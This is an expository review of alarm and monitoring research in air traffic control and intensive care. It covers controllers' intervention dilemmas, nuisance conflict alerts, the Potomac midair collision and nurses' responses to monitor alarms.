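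Waiting to intervene gives the controller better evidence and narrows the problem to fewer aircraft. But by then the situation is getting worse, and the controller has to give each crew detailed instructions in the time that remains, while nearby pilots may still be choosing their own paths. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and argue that training cannot remove it.

In their view, software that flags conflicts at a fixed threshold does not solve the problem, because designers must choose in advance between early and late intervention. With a low threshold, the controller receives alerts before there is good reason to act, and the alerts don't reflect what the controller knows about the traffic. With a high threshold, the controller takes over when the situation is already deteriorating. In either case, control switches abruptly from the pilots and their automation to the controller.

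Controllers may not learn the right threshold from experience either. After intervening late and having a close call, they may start to intervene sooner. But they cannot easily tell whether an early intervention was necessary, because they never see whether a conflict would have occurred without it. They may drift back to intervening late until the next close call.

The study explains how the dilemma arises but not how often controllers would face it. Dekker and Woods chose difficult incidents and did not ask the group to handle the same radio failure under existing rules, where it would also have been a serious problem. The participants had no practice with free flight, so the claim about training is inferred from the trade-off and was not tested.

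The controller is fully caught in the double bind only if adequate evidence arrives too late for the controller to act effectively. If software reliably predicts a conflict 20 minutes ahead and the controller needs two minutes to resolve it, the controller has 18 minutes in which intervention is both justified and useful. If an aircraft loses its radio during a climb, the controller may have no such interval.

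### Anomalies and exceptions

Dekker and Woods also argue that designers confuse anomalies with exceptions. An anomaly is behaviour in the process itself that departs from a standard or from expectations, such as two aircraft on converging paths. An exception is a judgement about how well others are handling a situation or will be able to handle it. If both crews have seen the convergence and one is about to descend, the anomaly may need no action from the controller. If neither crew has noticed, the anomaly is also an exception.

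Software can measure the distance between two aircraft much more easily than it can judge whether their crews are coping. Alerts based only on distance will therefore include many nuisance alerts, which activate for anomalies that someone is already resolving.

The distinction also weakens the claim that supervisors can ignore normal work. To judge whether others are coping, a supervisor needs to know their goals and difficulties. Dekker and Woods cite studies in which effective supervisors actively looked for this information instead of waiting for reports.

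### Whether better feedback would remove the dilemma

Dekker and Woods recommend that the automation keep the controller informed about how hard it is working to hold the situation within limits, instead of sounding an alarm when it can no longer cope. The controller could then ask about the cause and intervene gradually. Displays should show what may happen next and let the controller recognise unusual patterns at a glance. Controllers should also have simpler ways to intervene. In one of the simulations, they found it easier to tell aircraft in general which airspace to avoid than to give each one a new route.

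These changes would reduce the drawbacks of intervening early or late. Early signs of difficulty would let a controller prepare before taking over, so a late intervention would be less abrupt. Closing a block of airspace would be less disruptive than taking control of every aircraft, so controllers would need less evidence to justify doing it early. They would still have to decide how much difficulty warrants action. Dekker and Woods did not test the recommendations.

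Continuous feedback also takes attention, which management by exception was supposed to save. Controllers in the radio-failure exercise rejected constant announcements from pilots because the controllers would be too busy to listen. A display they could read at a glance might avoid that problem, but an aircraft in difficulty also has to be able to report its difficulty. The aircraft in the exercise could not, and controllers would have had to close a large area around it because nobody knew its altitude or destination.

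### Detecting conflicts while only monitoring

Free flight would also have changed how well controllers knew the traffic before any emergency. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) had controllers handle simulated traffic under two conditions. In one, they detected and resolved conflicts as usual. In the other, they only monitored aircraft and clicked a button when they detected a conflict. There were about 11 aircraft in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a set of notes on the study, gives detailed results for 14 controllers, although the study's abstract mentions 18.

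Controllers missed about 15% of potential conflicts in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic, with no significant difference between active control and monitoring. But monitors noticed conflicts later, an average of 197 seconds in advance, compared with 251 seconds for active controllers. The delay arose in heavy traffic, where monitors were almost two minutes slower. Monitoring did not significantly reduce mental workload, perhaps because active controllers found the traffic easier to follow but also had to resolve the conflicts.

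In *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Workload Under Mature Free Flight*, Duley, Masalonis and colleagues (2001) used the same traffic levels and had controllers monitor aircraft that sometimes changed altitude or speed to avoid each other. Red circles appeared around two aircraft that came within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers still had difficulty detecting conflicts. The circles appeared only after the aircraft had lost separation, so they could not have helped controllers prevent the loss.

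Endsley and colleagues tested how much freedom pilots could have before controllers' performance suffered. Ten controllers from Jacksonville, Florida, worked under current procedures and three levels of free flight. In free flight, pilots flew direct routes and, depending on the level, requested approval for deviations, announced them or made them without notice. Seven operational errors occurred when pilots gave no notice and six in the other three conditions combined, too few for a statistical conclusion. In the freer conditions, controllers knew less about where aircraft were, where they were going and whether they were following their clearances. They also rated their workload higher on one of the two main scales.

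Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, found that workload fell when 16 controllers monitored traffic instead of directing it. The difference from Endsley's result is understandable, because the monitoring controllers had nothing to resolve while watching a recording of traffic that an expert had already controlled. In busy traffic, they answered the telephone faster than active controllers but took twice as long to answer questions about the current situation, such as which of two aircraft was higher. Yet they did not think their awareness had declined. A controller who does not notice this loss has no reason to check the screen more carefully.

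These experiments tested monitoring without reliable early alerts, so they do not rule out management by exception with better software. A system that flagged conflicts ten minutes ahead could make up for a two-minute delay in noticing them. But to choose a safe solution, the controller would still need to know where the surrounding aircraft were, and that knowledge declined in the simulations by Endsley and by Willems and Truitt.

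### Checking aircraft against an agreed clearance

Conformance monitoring checks an aircraft against its clearance, which is the route, altitude or speed that the controller has approved. This gives the software a clearer standard than "normal" traffic. *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches* (Reynolds and Hansman, 2003) treats a departure from the clearance much as an engineer treats a fault in a machine. Its method uses a model to calculate from the clearance what the aircraft should be doing, compares this with the aircraft's observed behaviour, and applies a rule to decide whether the difference is large enough for an alert.

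No aircraft follows its route perfectly, and position measurements contain errors, so the rule has to permit some deviation. Reynolds and Hansman analyse the choice of how much to permit as a trade-off between false alarms and time to detection. A wider permitted band reduces false alarms, but an aircraft that has really left its route takes longer to cross the edge and be detected.

Suppose each aircraft's measured position normally varies around its route in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 nautical miles. A sector contains 15 aircraft, and the software checks each one every 12 seconds. One aircraft flying at 480 knots then turns 30 degrees off course, so it moves away from its route at four nautical miles a minute.

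| Permitted deviation on each side | Normal positions outside the band | False alerts per hour in the sector | Time for the turning aircraft to leave the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile | 4.6% | about 205 | 15 seconds |
| 1.5 nautical miles | 0.27% | about 12 | 23 seconds |
| 2 nautical miles | 0.006% | about 0.3 | 30 seconds |

Doubling the band from one mile to two nearly eliminates false alerts but delays detection of a real turn by 15 seconds. Because the software checks every 12 seconds, it may also take up to 12 seconds to register the crossing. An aircraft only five degrees off course would need more than two minutes to leave a band of 1.5 miles. The example treats each check as independent, but real deviations usually last for several checks, so a controller would receive fewer separate alerts.

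Better measurements can reduce both false alerts and the time taken to detect a deviation. If the standard deviation fell to 0.25 miles, a band of 0.75 miles would produce as few false alerts as the 1.5-mile band in the table, and the turning aircraft would leave it in half the time. Using data from flight tests and simulators, Reynolds and Hansman found that more accurate and more frequent position reports made monitoring more effective when aircraft flew straight, level or at constant speed. Adding information about how the aircraft was moving also helped.

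Turns, climbs and descents were much harder to monitor. The software may be unable to predict exactly when the crew will begin a descent or how quickly the aircraft will turn, so many paths can be consistent with the clearance. Reynolds and Hansman suggest more precise procedures, better models of aircraft movement, or direct access to the crew's intentions, for example from the flight computer's settings.

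A conformance monitor detects anomalies in Dekker and Woods's sense. It can show that an aircraft has left its route, but not whether the crew is avoiding a storm or has made a mistake. It also needs an agreed plan, but in the freest version of free flight, pilots could change that plan without notice. In *Will Cost-Effectiveness Decisions Determine Future 4D Air Traffic Management Concepts?*, Brooker asks whether controllers could concentrate on conformance instead of also monitoring hazards, which would reduce their workload and its cost. That would require plans that reliably keep aircraft apart.

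### What remains of free flight

The National Research Council's panel accepted the case for more direct routes but rejected broad authority for pilots. It recommended that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated and that the new routes stay fairly fixed, so that controllers could learn the traffic patterns. By 2000, US practice was moving towards more central coordination. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics the Fallacies of Free Flight* (2000) describes planning meetings every two hours and a "playbook" of prepared alternative routes. Researchers continued to explore having pilots separate their own aircraft. In *For Spacious Skies*, Wing and Cotton (2011) proposed "Autonomous Flight Rules" for US airspace.

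In Europe's free route airspace, airlines can plan a direct path between entry and exit points without following fixed airways, but flights remain under air traffic control. European rules required countries to introduce it across borders by the end of 2025, according to ATC Network's *Benefits of Free Route Airspace implementation in Europe*. SESAR JU's *Cross-border free route airspace enables more efficient* reports that 36 countries and territories have introduced an initial version. France completed its free route airspace above 30,500 feet on 19 March 2026, according to FABEC (2026), a group of west European states that coordinate their airspace. Airlines can now plan direct flights across two million square kilometres of the group's airspace.

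The European ATM Master Plan's *Enhanced Free Route Airspace Operations* (2022) allows route restrictions in busy, complex airspace where unlimited choice would threaten capacity, though authorities should keep them to a minimum. In flight, the crew still needs a controller's clearance to change route or altitude, and the controller remains responsible for noticing when two aircraft are on converging paths.

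## Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Controllers in the United States receive conflict alerts when aircraft are converging, and low-altitude alerts when an aircraft is about to fly too close to the ground or an obstacle. Both have been in use long enough for researchers to study how skilled operators respond to alerts that are often wrong or useless.

### How the software projects a conflict

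A simple formula describes the projection behind a conflict alert. If r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and v is its relative velocity, a straight-line projection puts them

d(t) = |r + v × t|

apart after t seconds. The alert activates if d(t) falls to the required separation within the look-ahead time, T, while the projected vertical gap is also too small. Working systems add corrections for noisy radar data and for aircraft that are already manoeuvring.

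T must leave enough time for people to act on the alert. The controller has to look at the right screen, read the altitudes, decide what to do and tell the pilot, who must acknowledge the instruction and carry it out. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research in which an exchange about a manoeuvre took roughly 11 seconds, and an aircraft set up for landing needed another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. They conclude that controllers and pilots need at least 20 seconds, and probably longer. Some conflicts develop faster than that. For example, two aircraft landing on closely spaced parallel runways lose separation almost immediately if one suddenly turns 20 degrees towards the other.

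As with planned turns, the software does not account for the planned end of a climb or descent. Suppose one aircraft is climbing through 9,000 feet and will stop at 10,000, while another on a crossing path is descending through 12,000 feet and will stop at 11,000. Both change altitude at 2,000 feet a minute. After 30 seconds they level off with the required 1,000 feet between them. Software that only extends their present paths calculates that the gap will keep shrinking, so it activates an alert if its look-ahead time is over 30 seconds. The controller prevented this conflict when assigning the altitudes, but the software has no record of those assignments, whereas a conformance monitor starts from the clearance.

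Visual separation causes a similar problem. A pilot who can see another aircraft may accept responsibility for staying clear of it, and the two can then pass much closer than the radar minimum, which the software still applies. Controllers sometimes record visual separation only on a paper strip, or not at all. They also make arrangements in advance with military, training and helicopter flights. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that these flights made up 52% of the aircraft in conflict alerts at en route centres, which handle traffic between airports, and 43% at terminal facilities, which handle traffic near them.

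Low-altitude alerts depend on a grid that stores a minimum safe altitude for each cell of the map. Large cells make this minimum imprecise, because one tall mast can raise it for a wide area. In one recording, a pilot asked why flying the published approach set off low-altitude alerts. The controller answered that someone had set up the grid with the wrong altitudes, but controllers still had to pass on the alerts.

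### How controllers responded to 785 alerts

FAA executives asked for a study of air traffic control alerts in 2006, after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna. In both cases, the controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly responded to an alert. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended a redesign of the alerts the same year, citing 11 accident investigations. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) reports that controllers had long complained of nuisance alerts, but few researchers had formally studied them.

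Allendoerfer and colleagues matched records of 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude alerts with recordings of what controllers said. They counted any relevant message to a pilot or another controller as a response, whether it came before or after the alert.

| | En route centres | Terminal facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts examined | 231 | 376 |
| Conflict alerts with no response | 62% | 44% |
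| Conflict alerts estimated to be nuisance or unnecessary | up to 87% | up to 81% |
| Low-altitude alerts examined | 46 | 132 |
| Low-altitude alerts with no response | 91% | 61% |
| Low-altitude alerts estimated to be nuisance or unnecessary | up to 97% | up to 87% |

None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft properly separated. Many alerts were also too short to prompt a useful response. At en route centres, 31% of conflict alerts lasted no more than one 12-second radar update.

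Of the 394 aircraft that received a response to a conflict, 67% received it before the alert activated. When the first response came after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for a traffic advisory, which tells a pilot about another aircraft, and 88 seconds for a routine instruction such as a turn or climb. Controllers apparently judged that most of these situations could wait. In the three cases where the first response was an instruction clearly aimed at the conflict, the median delay was four seconds.

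The estimate that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance or unnecessary includes both alerts that drew no response and alerts that activated after the controller had already responded. At en route centres, 62% of alerts drew no response, and 67% of the remaining 38%, or about 25% of all alerts, activated after the controller had responded, for a total of 87%. The same calculation for terminal facilities gives about 81%.

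Both parts of the estimate are open to question. The method counts an alert that drew no radio message as a nuisance, but the alert may have led the controller to check the screen and correctly decide to do nothing, or the controller may never have noticed it and the aircraft happened to pass safely. The 67% is a share of aircraft, not of alerts, and it combines both kinds of facility. An earlier response also does not prove that the alert was redundant, because a controller can tell a pilot about another aircraft and then lose track of both. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell what each controller knew when the alert activated.

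The study also could not test the concern that had prompted it, that nuisance alerts desensitise controllers. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 low-altitude alerts in its wider sample preceded an operational error, so the sample contained no case in which a controller ignored an alert and lost separation. The concern came from research in other fields.

### Why a second study found no cry-wolf effect

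Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked directly for that desensitisation in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. In a companion article, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), they note that investigators had partly attributed some collisions to a cry-wolf effect, which was a reason to expect desensitisation.

The team examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts from five facilities and classified 47% of the alerts as false and the rest as true. They also checked whether an aircraft had changed its path, how soon, and whether the aircraft had lost separation. But facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert, as they had in the FAA study.

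The 47% from Wickens and colleagues is the share of alerts that were false, while the 87% from Allendoerfer and colleagues is the share that gave the controller no useful information. Both figures could be right, because a true alert isn't useful if the controller has already dealt with the conflict. For example, if 47 of 100 alerts are false and controllers have already dealt with 40 of the 53 true conflicts, 87 alerts are useless to them. This is only an illustration, since the two studies used different samples.

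Controllers' early action may also explain why the cry-wolf effect did not appear. In the laboratory, false alarms did the most harm when people could not check them. A controller can check a conflict alert against the radar display, and often already knows about the conflict. If controllers find most conflicts themselves, their response to a true alert depends little on how much they trust it.

That explanation does not cover the rare conflicts that controllers overlook, where alerts matter most. Average response times could look good even if controllers responded badly to those few alerts. The comparison also includes only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. If controllers at all five had become equally desensitised, comparing the facilities would not reveal it.

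Radar tracks leave out much of what controllers do. They show that an aircraft turned, but not whether the controller heard the alert or whether the turn was already part of the flight plan. They also miss most advisories, because telling a pilot about nearby traffic may not change the aircraft's path. In the FAA study, 125 of the 394 aircraft that received a response were given an instruction. Radar data alone would probably have shown no response for many of the other 269. Voice recordings capture advisories, but neither source shows when a controller looks at the screen and decides that no action is needed.

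### When almost every alert is false

*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), a study from Cranfield University in Britain, found a far higher share of false alerts. It covered all 315 conflict alerts that a system in West African upper airspace produced over 11 months. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them (99.4%) to be false. The causes included human factors and a technical fault in how the system combined aircraft positions from different sensors.

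In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 reported that false alerts increased their workload, and 10 reported that false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. These are the controllers' own impressions, and with only two true alerts in 11 months, nobody could measure whether responses to true alerts had worsened. The system produced about one conflict alert a day, so its problem was unreliability more than volume. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) also raises the possibility that a false conflict alert could lead controllers to disregard other alerts that use the same sound.

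People sometimes respond to nuisance alerts by disabling them. An accident investigation in the 1990s found that someone at an FAA facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude alerts with paper and masking tape. According to IFATCA (2024), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, nuisance alerts have led some air traffic service providers to switch off their safety systems completely. A study that measures only how quickly controllers respond to working alerts would miss that loss of protection.

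### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. A conflict alert had activated in the control tower 26 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

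One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although the tower had enough staff to divide the work. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that the jet was south of them and would be circling to runway 33, but radio interference cut out the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet and was probably looking at the wrong lights among those of several approaching aircraft.

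The controller intended to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter, but he turned to other traffic and didn't tell them. In the two minutes before the collision, he and the pilots on his frequencies made 29 radio transmissions. About 90 seconds before the collision, the number of aircraft he was handling rose to 12. He had earlier felt "a little overwhelmed" with 10.

| Time before collision | Event |
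|---|---|
| 26 seconds | The conflict alert activates while the controller is talking to a medical helicopter. |
| About 20 seconds | The controller asks the Army crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 17 seconds | He tells them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter briefly presses a transmit button and blocks most of the message. |
| Soon afterwards | The instructor pilot again reports an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation, and the controller approves. |
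| About 1 second | The jet's crew sees the helicopter. |

The controller responded about six seconds after the alert, partly because he was finishing the other conversation. That was fast compared with the delays of more than a minute typical in 2007. It is unclear how much the alert prompted him, since he recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan.

The content of his response was the larger problem. FAA rules require a controller to issue a safety alert immediately on recognising that two aircraft are dangerously close. This is a spoken message to the pilot, separate from the software's conflict alert. It begins with "traffic alert", gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, advises a turn, climb or descent, ending with the word "immediately". The controller issued no safety alert to either crew. His question to the helicopter crew did not say where the jet was, and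 the instruction to pass behind it did not reach them.

The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision. About 20 seconds remained when the controller first spoke, which was roughly the minimum that Allendoerfer and colleagues had estimated for the whole process from recognising an alert to changing an aircraft's path. But a crew can begin to manoeuvre before finishing its reply, and even a small change of path might have prevented the collision.

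The NTSB attributes the controller's choice mainly to workload, time pressure and expectation. Asking whether the crew could see the jet took less thought than working out its position and a safe manoeuvre. Visual separation had also worked repeatedly at this airport, so he expected the helicopter to stay clear.

### Frequent alerts with only one level of urgency

Controllers at the airport described conflict alerts as "pretty common". The alert tone was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the 30 minutes before the collision. Some alerts lasted through several transmissions, so there were fewer than 18 separate alerts. Radar replay for the last 18 minutes shows five activations, about one every three and a half minutes. Controllers said alerts often activated for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after controllers had dealt with the conflict.

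The system used one algorithm to look for conflicts along straight paths, another for conflicts involving manoeuvres and a third for aircraft that were already close together. All three produced the same sound, the same flashing "CA" beside each aircraft and the same entry in a list, so the controller had to judge the severity of each conflict from other information. In the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) told the NTSB's board that desensitisation was a concern because alerts were so common at the airport.

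There is little direct evidence that desensitisation affected this controller, although the concern is reasonable. He acted within seconds, and his assistant also heard the alert. The operations supervisor did not remember it, but the NTSB thought the supervisor was probably less alert after more than two hours in that role without a break. Repeated nuisance alerts might have made the controller more likely to ask a routine question than to give an urgent order, but the workload and his trust in visual separation could also explain that choice.

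The collision also shows a weakness in counting alerts as unnecessary whenever the controller has already responded. The controller first advised the helicopter about 90 seconds before the conflict alert, close to the median of 95 seconds for early advisories in the FAA study. Based on timing alone, this alert would have been grouped with those for conflicts that controllers had already addressed. But the first advisory had not resolved the conflict, and the controller needed to reconsider whether the helicopter crew had seen the jet.

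### An alert that designers suppressed near the ground

The jet carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of the tower. TCAS gives two levels of alert. A traffic advisory announces "Traffic, traffic", while the more urgent resolution advisory is an instruction to climb or descend. The crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but it did not give the helicopter's position. Their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were busy with a difficult night approach.

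The system did not issue a resolution advisory because its designers had suppressed such advisories below 900 feet during descent. They chose that altitude to limit nuisance alerts with the technology they had. Aircraft often pass close together near airports, and an unnecessary instruction to climb can disrupt a landing. On this flight, however, the crew did not receive the instruction they most needed because of the limit.

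Newer technology might allow a lower cutoff without as many nuisance alerts. The NTSB describes simulations of the accident using ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS that models collision risk more accurately. When investigators allowed the system to give resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. Simulating one accident doesn't measure how often the lower cutoff would interrupt safe landings, so the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether the change is feasible before requiring it.

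### Graded alerts

The NTSB recommended that the FAA improve the tower's conflict alert system so that alerts are "more salient and meaningful" according to the severity of the conflict. It also recommended that the FAA then train controllers to use the improved system. At the investigative hearing, an FAA human factors manager testified that available software changes could use different colours or sounds depending on which of the three algorithms had activated.

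That would give controllers more information, but which algorithm detected a conflict may not reliably indicate its severity. A conflict along straight paths could be a minute away or only seconds away. To meet the recommendation, the software would also need to distinguish these cases.

Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended graded alerts in 2007 and sketched a three-level version. When a loss of separation was still some time away, a small red "CA" would flash slowly without a sound. As it got closer, the aircraft's whole label would turn red and a slow, low tone would begin. If it was imminent, the label would flash quickly with a fast, high tone, and the controller would have to issue a safety alert and an immediate instruction. They also suggested basing the levels on the likelihood of a loss of separation, which would require data on how similar situations had ended.

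Sound could help convey these levels. In *A Handbook for Signal Design*, an FAA-funded guide published in May 2025, Ruskin and Ruskin advise that building urgency into an alert's sound can make its purpose clearer. But Allendoerfer and colleagues caution that louder or more conspicuous alerts can make matters worse if nuisance alerts remain as common.

The NTSB expects graded alerts to reduce mental effort and speed up responses to the most serious conflicts. In the Potomac collision, a faster response would have saved at most a few seconds. The top level of the 2007 design might have helped more by prompting the controller to issue a safety alert rather than ask a question. Nobody has tested whether it would do so under that workload. Graded alerts did not improve conflict detection in Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments.

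Visual separation would make the alert levels hard to set at this airport. From October 2021 to December 2024, airplanes and helicopters there came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. If the software calculated severity only from distance and closing speed, many routine passes could trigger an urgent alert. Raising the threshold to exclude them could delay the alert when a crew was watching the wrong aircraft.

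Allendoerfer and colleagues also proposed that facilities look for places where nuisance alerts cluster and consider suppressing alerts there unless a conflict became more urgent. But a cluster can reveal a dangerous route. Before suppressing alerts, a facility would need to check whether aircraft in that area were safely separated or had only avoided a collision so far.

### Why the NTSB did not blame alert fatigue

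The NTSB found that the probable cause lay mainly with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to the approach path for runway 33, failed to review the route regularly and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving, despite the known limits of pilots' ability to see and avoid other aircraft.

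Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet and the tower team's loss of awareness under a heavy workload, which contributed to the lack of safety alerts. The Army had not made its pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be, and the helicopter was flying above the route's maximum altitude. The NTSB listed the limits of both aircraft's alerting systems as a contributing factor. It did not mention alert fatigue or the design of the tower's conflict alert in its statement of probable cause.

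Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots used one safety programme to file 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. The FAA had access to many sources of safety data but did not identify the collision risk. In March 2025, it removed the section of the helicopter route that passed near the runway 33 approach.

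## Bedside monitor alarms and sepsis alerts

The limits on a bedside monitor apply to the patient's condition, much as the limit in a conflict alert applies to the distance between two aircraft. A patient can cross a limit even when no clinician has made a mistake, and the alarm does not show how to respond. Sepsis alerts also concern the patient's condition rather than the clinician's orders, but they combine many measurements into one estimate of risk.

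### How a monitor compares vital signs with limits

An intensive care monitor measures heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation (the share of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen). Each measurement has an upper limit, a lower limit or both. If a measurement stays beyond a limit for a few seconds, the monitor sounds a tone or displays a message. A separate program analyses the heart's electrical signal, the ECG, and activates an alarm when it detects an abnormal rhythm, or arrhythmia.

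Manufacturers supply default limits, hospitals revise them, and clinicians can adjust them for each patient. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) lists the settings in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The manufacturer's limits for heart rate were 50 and 150 beats a minute, and the hospital had lowered the upper limit to 130. The hospital's lower limit for oxygen saturation was 90%. Nurses there could change the limits for a patient. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) describes a children's hospital in Philadelphia where doctors chose one of four sets of limits according to the patient's age, and nurses needed a doctor's order to change them.

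Most readings that cross an alarm limit do so briefly. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A sensor can lose its signal when the patient moves, and a stable patient whose normal value is close to a limit will cross it repeatedly. Suppose a patient's measured oxygen saturation follows a bell curve centered on 92%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Lowering the limit from 90% to 88% would reduce the share of readings below it from about 9% to 0.4%, with no change in the patient's condition.

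An alarm that stops by itself may still have been useful. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 94% of oxygen alarms were lower-priority and that two-thirds of those ended without anyone silencing them. The monitor's records could not show whether the baby had recovered without help or a nurse had turned up the oxygen.

### Counting alarms in intensive care

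Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms for 461 adults over 31 days in March 2013. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of arrhythmia and judged 88.8% of them false. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, to 97% for an abnormally slow ventricular rhythm. Two-thirds of the alarms for asystole, in which the heart stops beating, were false. One patient with a weak signal in most ECG leads produced 45% of the alarms examined, so these shares do not describe a typical patient.

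Better software could have prevented many of the false alarms without a looser limit. In 91% of the false asystole alarms that Drew and colleagues checked for a visible heartbeat, at least one of the seven available leads clearly showed one, but the software did not use every lead. Movement such as toothbrushing could also look like a dangerous rhythm in six leads while the seventh stayed normal.

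True alarms often needed no action either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and guidelines advise treating it in hospital if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for it, and only 12 episodes lasted that long. But all 12 were life-threatening, and a monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding an alarm would have delayed the response to them. Drew and colleagues favour a wait of 10 seconds, which would have removed 85% of the true alarms.

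Other alarms came from limits that nobody had adjusted for the patient. One patient had atrial fibrillation, a persistent irregular rhythm, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, while the alarm's upper limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the repeated rhythm alarm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Some limits no longer served a medical purpose. Monitors activated 854,901 alarms for premature ventricular contractions, which are extra heartbeats. In the 1960s, doctors believed that these led to fatal rhythms, so nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on such drugs than on a placebo. Hospitals stopped the treatment, but monitors were still detecting the beats 24 years after the trial. The San Francisco hospital had at least silenced these alarms.

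Drew and colleagues' counts show that most alarms gave nurses little information. The researchers did not measure how staff responded, including whether nurses had begun to ignore alarms, or how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

### Do nurses respond more slowly after useless alarms?

Some deaths suggest that nurses do ignore alarms. In 2010, the press reported on a patient whose monitor had activated several alarms for a low heart rate before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. PSNet cites a *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to failures to heed monitor alarms. But a count of deaths does not show how often nurses ignore alarms, or why.

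Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses in the rooms of 40 children for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation at the bedside. In intensive care, 76% of alarms for clinical conditions were correct but 13% were actionable. On the general ward, the figures were 39% and 1%. Heart rate alarms in intensive care were correct 95% of the time and actionable 1% of the time, so a more accurate sensor would have eliminated few of them.

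About 44% of the potentially critical alarms went off while a clinician was already in the room. In Dekker and Woods's terms, these would be anomalies but not exceptions if the clinician was dealing with the problem. For the rest, the researchers measured how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in, and compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms for the same patient in the previous two hours.

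| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, median response | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, median response | Ward, modelled response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 2.8 min | 9.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.5 min | 8.3 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled response times rise steadily, but the median times on the ward do not. After 80 or more useless alarms, half of the ward responses came within 8.3 minutes, faster than in the quietest group. The slowest quarter took more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the quietest group. Nurses apparently kept answering some alarms promptly but left others much longer.

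Alarm fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would workload, because a nurse busy with another child may respond slowly. A nurse may also have learned that one child's sensor is unreliable. Waiting is then a reasonable judgement, like those of Manzey's plant operators. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for such differences, and deliberately approached nurses whose patients produced many alarms.

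Their next study was larger, covering 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, and did adjust for other factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time. The median response time was 10.4 minutes overall and 1.2 minutes for potentially lethal arrhythmias. Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for those with more than two. Nurses also responded about twice as fast if the child had already had an alarm that needed intervention. Bonafide's team proposed that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening.

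That result is evidence against fatigue that builds up within two hours, but not against fatigue that develops more slowly. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports slower responses at the end of the workday and among nurses with chronic alarm fatigue.

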